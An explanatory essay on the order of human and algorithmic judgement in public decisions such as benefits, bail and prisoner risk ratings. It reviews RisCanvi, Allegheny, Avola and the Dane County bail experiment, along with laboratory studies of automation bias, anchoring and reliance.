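# Should the official or the algorithm judge first? The order of human and machine judgement in public decisions

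## What does it mean for the human to judge before or after the machine?

In a machine-assisted public decision, a public body uses a computer system to help it decide something about a particular person, household or business. The body might be a council deciding whether to pay a benefit, a court setting bail, a prison service considering a request for leave, or an inspectorate choosing which restaurants to visit. The system might be a simple scoring formula or a statistical model trained on thousands of past cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from the justice systems of seven countries, including the United States, China, Estonia and Spain. It notes that the system usually supports an official rather than deciding alone. The system gathers and summarises information, or it recommends a decision.

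Where the system makes a recommendation, the official and the machine both judge the same case, and somebody has to decide which goes first. In most public bodies, the machine judges first. The alternative is for the official to commit to a view before seeing the machine's.

Any such decision involves four jobs. Gathering information means collecting payslips, tenancy agreements and records from other agencies. Assessing means drawing a conclusion from them, for instance that a household's income is below the limit. Deciding gives that conclusion legal effect, for instance by granting or refusing a payment. Reviewing means checking an assessment or a decision and changing it where it is wrong. A machine can take over any of these jobs, and the official's role depends on which. An official who receives a summary of the file still has to assess the case. One who receives a recommendation already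 has an assessment, and can end up reviewing rather than deciding, even though her job title is the same and she still signs the decision. The question of order is mainly about assessing, but gathering and assessing overlap, because leaving an important letter out of a summary in effect gives it no weight.

Public decisions also have to meet standards that a shop choosing which shoes to advertise can ignore. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must justify the decision to someone entitled to ask, and faces consequences if the justification fails. Transparency means that the person affected, and outsiders such as courts and auditors, can find out how the decision was made and what part the machine played. Democratic control means that citizens can set and change the rules under which officials and machines decide, through elected representatives and other public channels.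 Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, cite accountability as a reason to keep a person involved at all, because a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically. That reason doesn't settle whether the person should judge before or after the machine.

### What "human-in-the-loop" leaves open

"Human-in-the-loop" commonly refers to any arrangement in which a person takes part before a machine-assisted decision takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use the term both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose classifying human involvement by its causal role. Involvement is constitutive if no decision can be made without the person's contribution, which they compare to a gate. It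 is corrective if the system produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them, which they compare to a switch. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for constitutive involvement and call corrective involvement "human-on-the-loop".

One test is whether decisions still go out when the official is absent. If they stop, her approval is a necessary part of each decision, whereas if they continue, she can at most intervene. An older scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" next to "the computer acts unless the human objects in time", but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two. They add that requiring approval does little to guarantee thought. An official who must click "approve" on every claim has a constitutive role, meaning that no decision is made without her, however little she reads. Clicking does not make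 her an overseer, because they define oversight as a corrective role that requires preparation and a real capacity to step in.

None of this determines the order of judgement. An official who confirms a machine's recommendation is a gate, and so is one who writes down her own view before seeing it. A second distinction in Baum and Laux comes closer. They ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system, which they call complementary, or through it, which they call hybrid. Their example of the complementary kind is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning. That fairly describes what the judge is supposed to do, but whether her reasoning stays separate once she has seen the score is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on when she sees it.

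*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two workflows for decision support. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees a recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In a human-first workflow, the person must make a provisional decision before any recommendation appears. "Human-first" here refers only to timing, not to a promise to put people before technology. It doesn't guarantee the human the last word either, since an agency could collect the official's view first and then let a panel outvote her.

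The research literature also uses the term "human-first" loosely. Le and colleagues apply it to a design in which people simply wait thirty seconds before the recommendation appears, and to another in which they see it only on request. Neither design requires people to record a provisional judgement, which a strict human-first order would. Of the designs the paper lists, only the one called "update" does so. Participants decide, then see the machine's prediction, then revise their decision if they wish.

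### One housing-benefit claim, five arrangements

Suppose a baker claims housing benefit from his council. A credit record still lists his brother at the address. If the brother lived there, his wages would put the household over the income limit and the council would have to refuse the claim. But he moved out in March, and a scanned letter from the landlord on page 14 of the file confirms it, so the council should pay. The council's system has matched the credit record but cannot process the scan, and its output is "refuse".

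Under machine-first review, the official opens the claim and sees "Refuse: undeclared second income", with one button to confirm and one to modify. She knows the machine's conclusion before she knows anything else about the baker. If she reads the file at all, she does so with a refusal already in mind, and she considers the landlord's letter as a reason to overturn that conclusion rather than as evidence for forming her own. Agudo and colleagues describe machine-first review as the usual sequence in the public sector. The system displays its assessment and the official validates or modifies it, but she never states a judgement of her own.

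The council could instead show the official the file and the recommendation together and ask for a decision. Le and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in an experiment on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house alongside the machine's predicted price band and the evidence for it, then chose low, medium or high. In the council's case, whether the official first reads the letter or the word "refuse" depends on her habits and the page layout, and nobody records which. She does at least have to produce an answer, but she sees the machine's answer before recording her own, so simultaneous display is best understood as a milder form of machine-first review.

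In the human-first order, the official reads the file before she sees the machine's recommendation. She reads as far as page 14, enters "pay" as her provisional judgement, and notes that the brother left in March, citing the landlord's letter. The machine's recommendation, "Refuse: second adult on credit record", then appears as a second opinion, and she may keep her answer or change it. Because she has already recorded her own view, she can see where the machine's output differs from it and check whether the credit record is older than the letter. If the brother had still been living there and she had overlooked the credit record, the same message would have given her a chance to catch her mistake.

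The official may also never see the machine's answer. She records "pay", the system separately produces "refuse", and a rule combines the two. For a numerical estimate, the rule could be an average. For a yes-or-no decision, it can send disagreements to an adjudicator, a further person or panel who settles them. Berger and colleagues call their version the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated how the tree would have performed on ten existing datasets, using answers that people had given without advice. The datasets contained over 41,000 human decisions on skin lesions, deepfakes, hotel reviews, rearrest and other matters. The tree beat the ordinary practice of advising a human in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. Only rearrest is close to the work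 of a court or a benefits office, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for public bodies.

The tree also needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, which would matter to a council with a backlog. An agency copying the idea could easily miss that the tie-breakers in those calculations had judged alone, without seeing either of the earlier answers. An adjudicator who reads both answers before opening the baker's file is in much the same position as an official under machine-first review, except that the adjudicator has seen two opinions rather than one.

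Triage puts the machine earlier still, because the system decides which cases a human sees. Suppose the council lets the system settle the claims it scores as clear and pass the doubtful ones to staff. If the system refuses the baker's claim automatically, no official knows the claim exists or reads the letter on page 14. Officials are then corrective at best, in Baum and Laux's terms. They might audit a batch of refusals every month, but such an audit changes how the system handles later claims and comes too late for the baker's.

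If the system passes the baker's claim to an official, she may see no score or recommendation, but she still knows that the machine picked it out as doubtful. That selection is itself an assessment. An agency that uses the machine for triage has therefore put the machine first, even if its officials always judge the files they receive before seeing any score or recommendation.

### Relying too much, relying too little

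The order matters mainly because of two tendencies, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, as when the official confirms the refusal with the landlord's letter open beside her. Agudo and colleagues cite a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 per cent when the support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure or answer people see to influence their later judgement, whatever its source. A colleague's remark can act as an anchor, and so can an official's own first impression. A machine's answer that comes first can trigger both tendencies. If it comes second, it can't anchor the official's initial judgement, but an official who defers to computers may still defer to it.

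*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe results, not causes. Some researchers, including Le and colleagues, treat anchoring on a recommendation as roughly the same as over-reliance. The two are better kept apart, because an official can over-rely for reasons unrelated to the order of judgement, such as a target of forty claims a day.

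On that definition, a council could measure over-reliance by counting the wrong recommendations its officials confirmed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this count has a serious flaw. It mixes officials who gave up a right answer because of the machine with officials who would have been wrong without it. To separate the two groups, the researchers borrow the judge-advisor system, a design from older research on human advisers in which the "judge" is the person who decides.

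*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is a recent example of the design. In one of its tasks, each participant read a defendant's profile, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, predicted again, and gave a new confidence rating. The experiment therefore recorded an initial judgement, the AI's advice and a final judgement for every case.

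If each entry is either right or wrong, eight combinations are possible. In four of them the initial judgement and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues set those aside because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the machine if she already agreed with it. The other four are the outcomes researchers can measure. The last two rows of the table change the facts of the baker's case so that the brother does still live at the address.

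| Initial judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome | In the baker's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | She enters "pay", sees "refuse", keeps "pay" |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | She enters "pay", sees "refuse", changes to "refuse" |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | She enters "pay", sees "refuse", changes to "refuse" |
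| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | She enters "pay", sees "refuse", keeps "pay" |

The official makes the same entries in the second and third rows, and only the facts about the brother determine that one is a failure and the other a success. Measuring reliance therefore requires a reliable way to establish the right answer, as well as the three entries.

Schemmer and colleagues turn the outcomes into two ratios:

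Relative self-reliance = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right initial judgement and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance = cases of correct reliance on the AI ÷ all cases with a wrong initial judgement and right advice

Someone who always knew when to trust the machine would score 1 on both self-reliance and AI reliance. In their own experiment, about 200 people recruited online sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Those who received advice without an explanation scored roughly 0.72 on self-reliance and 0.30 on AI reliance, which means they mostly stood by their answers, whether right or wrong. Because the experimenters chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, these ratios describe how people respond to good and bad advice and do not predict how often a real office would err. Berger and colleagues found a similar imbalance across their ten datasets,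 where people who disagreed with the AI rejected wrong advice in 80 per cent of cases but accepted right advice in only 34 per cent.

Machine-first review leaves the first column of the table blank, because the council's log holds the machine's recommendation and the final decision but not what the official would have decided alone. Two offices could each process 1,000 claims, confirm the machine's recommendation in 950, and produce identical logs. In one office, the officials would have reached the same answer unaided in all 950. In the other, they would have done so in 700 and deferred to the machine in the remaining 250. Agudo and colleagues report an agreement rate of 96.8 per cent for RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and either explanation could account for it.

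A council in this position can still have staff decide a random sample of claims without the machine and compare the results with the rest. This would show whether the advice shifts decisions on average, and in which direction, but not which claimants lost their benefit because of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction from before the advice. With it, they can also compare the final decisions with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the human's and the machine's predictions.

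Asking for that prediction, however, turns machine-first review into a human-first order. Reliance figures from the judge-advisor design come from people who have already committed to a judgement, and it is uncertain whether those figures apply to officials who only confirm or modify the machine's judgement.

The initial judgement is also not always as independent as it is meant to be. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 participants sort fictitious patients into cold, influenza and dengue. They observed that repeated use of the AI could influence the estimates people gave before seeing its advice on the next patient. Similarly, an official on her two-hundredth claim of the month may enter "refuse" before any recommendation appears because she already expects the algorithm to recommend refusal.

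## In what order do public agencies use algorithms today?

In most of the systems that public bodies have described in any detail, officials see the machine's assessment before they record their own. But they have often done a lot of work on the case by then. Agencies also differ in how hard they make it for officials to depart from the machine's assessment.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Staff in Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009 to rate how likely a prisoner is to turn violent, break the terms of the sentence or reoffend. The ratings influence parole and other decisions. The fullest description of the procedure is in Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that the Catalan justice department published.

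Staff begin an evaluation by answering questions about the prisoner. The short version, called screening, covers ten risk factors, such as a history of violence, a drink or drug problem, or a lack of money. The software converts the answers into a rating of low or high for each of five risks: self-harm, violence inside the prison, breach of the sentence (for example, by not returning from leave), reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. Prisoners rated high on any of these risks then have a full evaluation, which covers 43 factors and adds a medium rating. People convicted of violent offences go straight to the full version.

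For three of the five risks, the software simply totals points. To screen for violence inside the prison, it adds 3 points for a history of violence, 3 for behaviour problems in prison, 3 for drink or drugs and 2 for a lack of money. It subtracts 3 if the prisoner is serving a sentence rather than awaiting trial. The cut-off for a high rating is 5. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money therefore scores 2, which is low, but he would reach 5 if the member of staff also recorded a drug problem. Her answers depend on her judgement, so she influences the rating before the software produces it.

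Once RisCanvi's rating appears, the official can press one button to validate it or another to modify it, according to Agudo and colleagues. A second person reportedly has to validate any modification, so disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. After answering 43 questions about a prisoner, the official probably has some idea of how dangerous he is. But she never has to state it, so RisCanvi is machine-first review even though a human enters the data. The next section covers the experiments that imitate it.

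The third version of RisCanvi, the latest that the audit describes, dates from June 2019 and introduced logistic regression, a statistical model that learns its weights from past cases, for general reoffending and breach of sentence. The other three risks kept the weights that experts had chosen in 2010. Dribia Data Research also tested how well the scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't. When one person from each group is compared, the full evaluation ranks the reoffender higher about 65 per cent of the time for general reoffending and 68 per cent for violent reoffending, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The auditors considered RisCanvi's results across the five risks comparable to those of similar tools abroad.

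In August 2024, Desmarais (2024) reported a less favourable audit, which questioned RisCanvi's reliability, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*. The auditing organisation Eticas (*Automating (In)Justice*) had also examined the tool from the outside, by reverse engineering, with the group Irídia. The tool is still widely used. According to Ara, staff had assessed 6,805 of the 8,488 people in the Catalan prison system as of December 2024, and the justice department was working on a new calibration.

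Spanish prisons also use an older formula, the ten-factor Risk Factor Table, for decisions on temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that more than 200 court rulings cited it in 2024. The formula rates foreign prisoners without local ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factor. When the rating is in the file, a judge reviewing a refusal of temporary release also sees it before ruling, however prison staff used it.

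### A child-protection hotline and a police custody desk

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. They first talk to the caller and look up the family in county records. They then run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the county will remove the child from home within two years. They make their recommendation after seeing the score. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override this.

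A technical fault once caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which gave researchers an unplanned test of the screeners. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners had seen with those the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override required approval. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look at the records themselves.

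The Allegheny result is important because it shows that trained staff handling real calls don't always defer blindly to an algorithm when they see its score first. It is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The fault affected particular inputs, so families with wrong scores may have differed from other families in ways that also influenced the screeners. The comparison also doesn't show what the same screeners would have done if they had recorded a recommendation before running the tool.

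Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a tool of this kind at the custody desk. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted arrested people into low, moderate and high risk of offending over the next two years. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes HART as a statistical model with 34 inputs, most of them about past offending. A moderate rating made someone a candidate for Checkpoint, a programme that lets people avoid prosecution if they keep to certain conditions. The custody officer made the decision, with the forecast as advice. The force has since stopped using HART.

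### Avola and the rules of Dutch social assistance

Several Dutch municipalities use Avola for benefit claims. It is a business rule engine, software that applies written rules, in this case those of Dutch social-assistance law, to the facts it receives. It makes no prediction about the applicant. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022, according to *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use.

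The applicant supplies information through a questionnaire, and an employee checks it. Avola then produces a report that gives its advice on whether the applicant is entitled to the benefit and shows how it applied the rules and which facts were decisive. The employee makes the decision and may depart from the advice. According to the Leiden region's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Assess assistance application*, an employee also makes the final decision there. Neither entry mentions a step where the employee records a view before opening the report.

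Avola applies the law instead of estimating a risk, so its advice on a claim can be plainly right or wrong. In its entry, Rotterdam says that only incorrect information can lead to wrong advice, since the city checks the rules and tolerates no errors in them. The city also acknowledges that wrong advice could lead an employee to refuse a benefit. The baker's out-of-date credit record would cause this problem.

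*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola in an unnamed Dutch city. The city's own impact assessment described errors as too marginal to quantify. The city did not track error rates, so it had no count of how often caseworkers caught wrong advice.

The same study is the source for the idea that it takes effort for a caseworker to depart from Avola. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers may work under time pressure and may have to write a justification that quality-assurance staff then check. The city's register could not show whether this was so, and no caseworker took part in the study, so her account is plausible but unconfirmed.

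### The Dane County experiment

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The experiment compared a judge's decisions with and without the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people awaiting trial.

At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines those scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

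The researchers had a recommendation for every case, and each recommendation had an even chance of being given to the judge. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. The design also assumes that arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so the recommendation could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the experiment. Restricting it to first arrests reduced the risk that a score from someone's earlier hearing would influence a later hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method on interim data, not as the experiment's final findings.

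Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the judge grants a signature bond and the person commits a new crime, the mistake is visible. But if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, so unnecessary bail goes undetected.

Randomisation gets around part of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of the experiment contains 100 people, of whom 75 would commit no crime on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gives 55 of those 75 a signature bond, so 20 face unnecessary cash bail. With the PSA, the judge gives it to 50, so 25 do. Researchers can count the 55 and the 50, because those people were released and committed no crime. They can't observe the 75, but chance has made it roughly equal in both halves, so it drops out of the comparison:

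Change in unnecessary cash bail = crime-free signature bonds without the PSA − crime-free signature bonds with the PSA

In the invented example, that is 55 − 50, or 5 more unnecessary bail decisions per 100 people. The method can measure how much the PSA changed the judge's error rate without determining the rate itself.

The PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. For new crimes, the researchers found no significant change in the overall error rate, in signature bonds followed by a crime, or in unnecessary cash bail. The same held for men, women, white and non-white people analysed separately. The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

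No group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the formula could have achieved. Where the judge had granted a signature bond, they could check the formula's recommendation against what happened. Where the judge had imposed cash bail but the formula recommended a signature bond, they considered both possible outcomes. Even with that uncertainty, following the formula alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The two generally did not differ significantly in the opposite error, a signature bond where cash bail was needed.

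Whether the judge or the formula is preferable depends on how bad each mistake is. Across all the cases, the evidence favours the judge working alone if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive, and they don't favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also tested Llama3, an open-source language model, which like the formula was harsher than the judge, though this result is little evidence about newer models.

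They then looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help, and found them only where the scores for missing court and committing a new crime were relatively high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The experiment defined a correct decision narrowly, by what someone would have done on a signature bond. It left out whether cash bail itself made a new crime more or less likely. Cash bail also doesn't always mean detention, since some people pay it and go home. The experiment compared decisions a judge made after seeing the PSA with decisions made without it. It had no group in which the judge recorded a decision, then saw the PSA and could revise.

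### What an agreement rate can show

An agreement rate, or adherence rate, is the share of cases in which the official's final decision matches the machine's. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation in slightly less than 70 per cent of cases without having seen it. Receiving it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, to around 75 per cent, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. A court that always showed the PSA would have only the 75 per cent in its records and might wrongly conclude that the judge relied on it heavily.

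Catalonia has no such comparison, so the reported 96.8 per cent agreement between officials and RisCanvi is hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues find it worrying because only 18 per cent of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rated high risk reportedly went on to reoffend. On a first reading, officials seem to be confirming a high-risk label that is wrong about four times out of five.

That reading can be checked against the 2024 audit, in which Dribia Data Research applied the current formulas to people who left prison in 2015 and whose records researchers followed until 2020. About 7 per cent of the group reoffended violently. The full evaluation would have rated as high risk 27.7 per cent of those who reoffended violently and 9.9 per cent of those who did not. Out of 1,000 people, that is roughly 19 who reoffended violently and 92 who did not. About 17 per cent of high ratings would therefore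 have gone to people who reoffended violently, which is close to the older figure.

But 17 per cent is well over twice the 7 per cent for the group as a whole, so the rating does pick out people at higher risk, even though most of them never reoffend violently. An official who confirms a high rating hasn't necessarily made a mistake. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the high ratings come true for reoffending of any kind, which is far more common. The main danger is that officials read "high risk" as "will probably do it". The screen makes that error more likely because, as Agudo and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how often high ratings come true.

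A single agreement rate also combines easy cases with hard ones. Most RisCanvi ratings are low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 ratings are low and 100 are high, and officials confirm every low rating but change 32 of the high ones. Agreement is then 96.8 per cent, the reported figure, although officials have rejected almost a third of the high ratings, which matter most for a prisoner's leave. If the 32 changes were spread evenly across all 1,000 ratings, only about 3 would be to high ratings.

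The Catalan and Wisconsin rates also measure different things. A Catalan prison official confirms or changes a risk rating, whereas the Dane County judge makes a bail decision that depends only partly on risk. The judge can accept that someone is risky and still consider cash bail unjustified.

An agreement rate can show that one prison never overrides the tool while another often does, or that overrides fell after the agency began requiring a second signature. But finding out whether officials defer too much requires a comparison like the ones in Dane County and Allegheny.

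### Why the machine usually goes first

We know of no public body that requires its officials to record a judgement before they see the machine's. The judge in Dane County decided some cases without the PSA, but this was for research, and the judge was not given the PSA afterwards as a second opinion.

Officials could judge first in any of these systems, and agencies rarely explain why they put the algorithm first instead. The most likely reasons are practical, such as speed. Dribia Data Research counted 104,604 full RisCanvi evaluations between 2010 and 2021, each covering at least four risks. If staff had first entered their own rating for every risk, they would have made more than 400,000 additional entries.

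Agencies also buy these tools to make decisions more consistent. Two officials who give RisCanvi the same answers about a prisoner will get the same rating, and Rotterdam's register entry lists the use of "an objective set of data" among Avola's advantages. A manager who wants to even out differences between caseworkers has little reason to collect their separate opinions first. In some systems, the design also requires the tool to come first. The RisCanvi screening, for example, determines who gets a full evaluation, so it has to happen before that evaluation.

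Software then tends to keep the order in place. A program can display a score as soon as it has the data, but hiding the score until the official has entered a view requires an extra field and a lock. Even small changes are difficult in Catalonia, where the auditors found that the RisCanvi formulas were inside the prison database and undocumented. One consultant at an outside supplier maintained them. Any change required a request to that supplier, and nobody had modified the code since the third version went live in 2019.

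## What happens to human judgement when the machine speaks first?

Experimenters test how early advice changes people's judgement by having one group judge a case before seeing the advice and another group judge it afterwards. They have found fairly consistently that people judge worse after seeing wrong advice. An agency would also need to know whether judging first leads to better decisions once people have seen the advice, but the evidence that it does is much weaker.

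### Judging a defendant after seeing a wrong rating

Agudo and colleagues came closest to imitating public practice in two experiments that copied the RisCanvi screen with its two buttons. In the first, 150 people recruited online in Spain judged three defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case they read a short description and seven witness statements, which pointed either all towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

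Everyone answered twice in each case. The machine-first group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen, choosing high, medium or low. The human-first group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The table shows how many people got the third case right at each step.

| Step | Machine-first group (76 people) | Human-first group (74 people) |
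|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 36.8% right | 66.2% right |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's wrong rating | 34.2% right | 43.2% right |

In the human-first group, 66.2 per cent judged the defendant correctly before seeing the wrong rating. In the machine-first group, only 36.8 per cent judged correctly just after seeing it. Taking the rating off the screen barely helped this group.

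The result reversed in the two cases where the AI was right, with 63.2 per cent of the machine-first group judging both correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of the human-first group. So early advice seemed to pull people towards the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong. An agency with an accurate tool could reasonably have read this as an argument for showing the tool's answer first.

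The second experiment was larger, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Participants now rated the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

Seeing a wrong AI rating first again made people's judgements worse, this time by 9 or 10 points on average. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI's rating to guilt, the human-first group put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average and the machine-first group at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI's rating to innocence, the human-first group averaged 79.8 and the machine-first group 70.8. In both cases, the machine-first group's average stayed on the correct side of the scale.

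When the machine's advice was correct, seeing it first helped only a little. The machine-first group's judgements were closer to the correct end of the scale by 2 points for innocent-looking defendants and 3.5 points for guilty-looking ones. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but a combined test showed a small effect. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice is less useful than it may seem.

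Their second experiment can't establish this, because they had made the cases deliberately easy. They removed the ambiguous witness statements to see whether a wrong rating would mislead people even when the answer was obvious. But if the answer is obvious, right advice has little to add. A measure of influence from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, helps to show why:

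Influence = (answer given − answer without advice) ÷ (machine's answer − answer without advice)

The score runs from 0, for someone who ignores the machine, to 1, for someone who adopts its answer. If an official would have put a risk at 20 per cent but answers 30 after seeing a machine estimate of 60, they have moved 10 of the 40 points towards the machine's estimate and score 0.25.

In the second experiment, wrong advice moved the judgement of an innocent-looking defendant from 18 to 28. If participants understood "high" as about 85 and "low" as about 15, that is about 15% of the way to the advice. Right advice with the same influence would move a judgement of 19 to a little over 18, a change that an experiment of this size could hardly detect. A constant, modest pull towards the machine's advice would therefore produce visible harm and almost no visible benefit in easy cases. The balance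 could be different in difficult cases, where people are unsure and have more to gain from advice.

The effect of early advice on overall accuracy also depends on how often the machine is wrong. In the second experiment, early wrong advice moved judgements about 9.5 points further from the correct end of the scale, and early right advice moved them about 2.75 points closer. If both averages are accurate, the harm and the benefit cancel out when the machine is wrong in about 22 per cent of cases. The AI in the experiment was wrong in 33 per cent. The benefit is too uncertain for an agency to use 22 per cent as a threshold, but early advice does not necessarily lower overall accuracy.

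### Once both groups have seen the advice

The figure of 66.2 per cent measures accuracy before people had seen any advice on the case, not the final accuracy of a human-first order. Once Agudo and colleagues' human-first group had seen the wrong rating and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2 per cent were right, compared with 34.2 per cent of the machine-first group at the same step. If the order made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four.

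Agudo and colleagues chose this comparison because machine-first review normally ends when the official confirms or modifies the rating. The gap is smaller still if we compare the last answer each group gave, at 43.2 per cent against 36.8. In the second experiment, 31.3 per cent of the human-first group and 29.5 per cent of the machine-first group were right in all three cases where the machine's advice was wrong, judged by their answers when they confirmed or modified the rating. This was a strict test, since someone with a two-in-three chance of being right in each case would get all three right only about 30 per cent of the time.

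Judging first therefore protected people's initial judgement, but much of that advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong rating. Agudo and colleagues accept this, which is partly why they want a third party to settle disagreements. They also don't report how accurate the human-first group was after seeing correct advice, so we can't tell from their results which order would produce more correct decisions across a whole caseload.

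Green and Chen's experiment can, at least for predictions by members of the public. In March 2019, they asked 1,156 people in the United States to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant read profiles of 40 real defendants and gave a probability for each, in steps of 10 per cent. Another 732 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Some participants worked alone, some saw a risk score with the profile, and some made a prediction, saw the score and predicted again.

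Green and Chen scored every prediction with a standard formula:

Score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 30 per cent for a defendant who stayed out of trouble and came to court earns 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. These were the average scores:

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score shown | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Risk score shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
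| Human-first: before seeing the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first: after seeing the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both tasks, people's final predictions were most accurate when they made an initial prediction before seeing the risk score. The advantage over showing the score with the profile was statistically significant but very small, at 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for loans. It looks larger as a share of the gap between unaided people and the risk score. For defendants, people who predicted first closed 60 per cent of that gap, compared with 46 per cent for people who saw the score with the profile. The risk score alone was still more accurate in both tasks.

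Much of the improvement came from learning. The human-first group's initial predictions about defendants scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who worked under the same conditions but never saw a risk score. The human-first group had seen the tool's answers to earlier cases, and their initial predictions improved as they went through the 40 profiles. They made about two-thirds of their total gain over unaided people before seeing the score for the current case.

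An agency might welcome this as training, although officials who learn to predict like the tool may learn its mistakes as well.

These results are compatible with those of Agudo and colleagues, who looked separately at cases in which they had made the advice wrong. Green and Chen used a tool that was better than most participants on average, and scores tended to be higher in the conditions where people matched its figure more often. Judging first could have helped in their study even if it did nothing to make people resist bad advice.

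A third experiment suggests that resisting bad advice may have a drawback. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and it identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt quick answers and make people think. They recorded an answer before seeing the advice, waited thirty seconds for it, or had to ask for it.

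When the advice was wrong, people in the forcing designs named the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the advice immediately and 49 per cent for people with no AI. Across all the questions, people were right 57 per cent of the time in the forcing designs, 56 per cent with immediate advice and 42 per cent alone. This suggests that people in the forcing designs made less use of the advice when it was right, which offset their advantage over people who saw it immediately when it was wrong.

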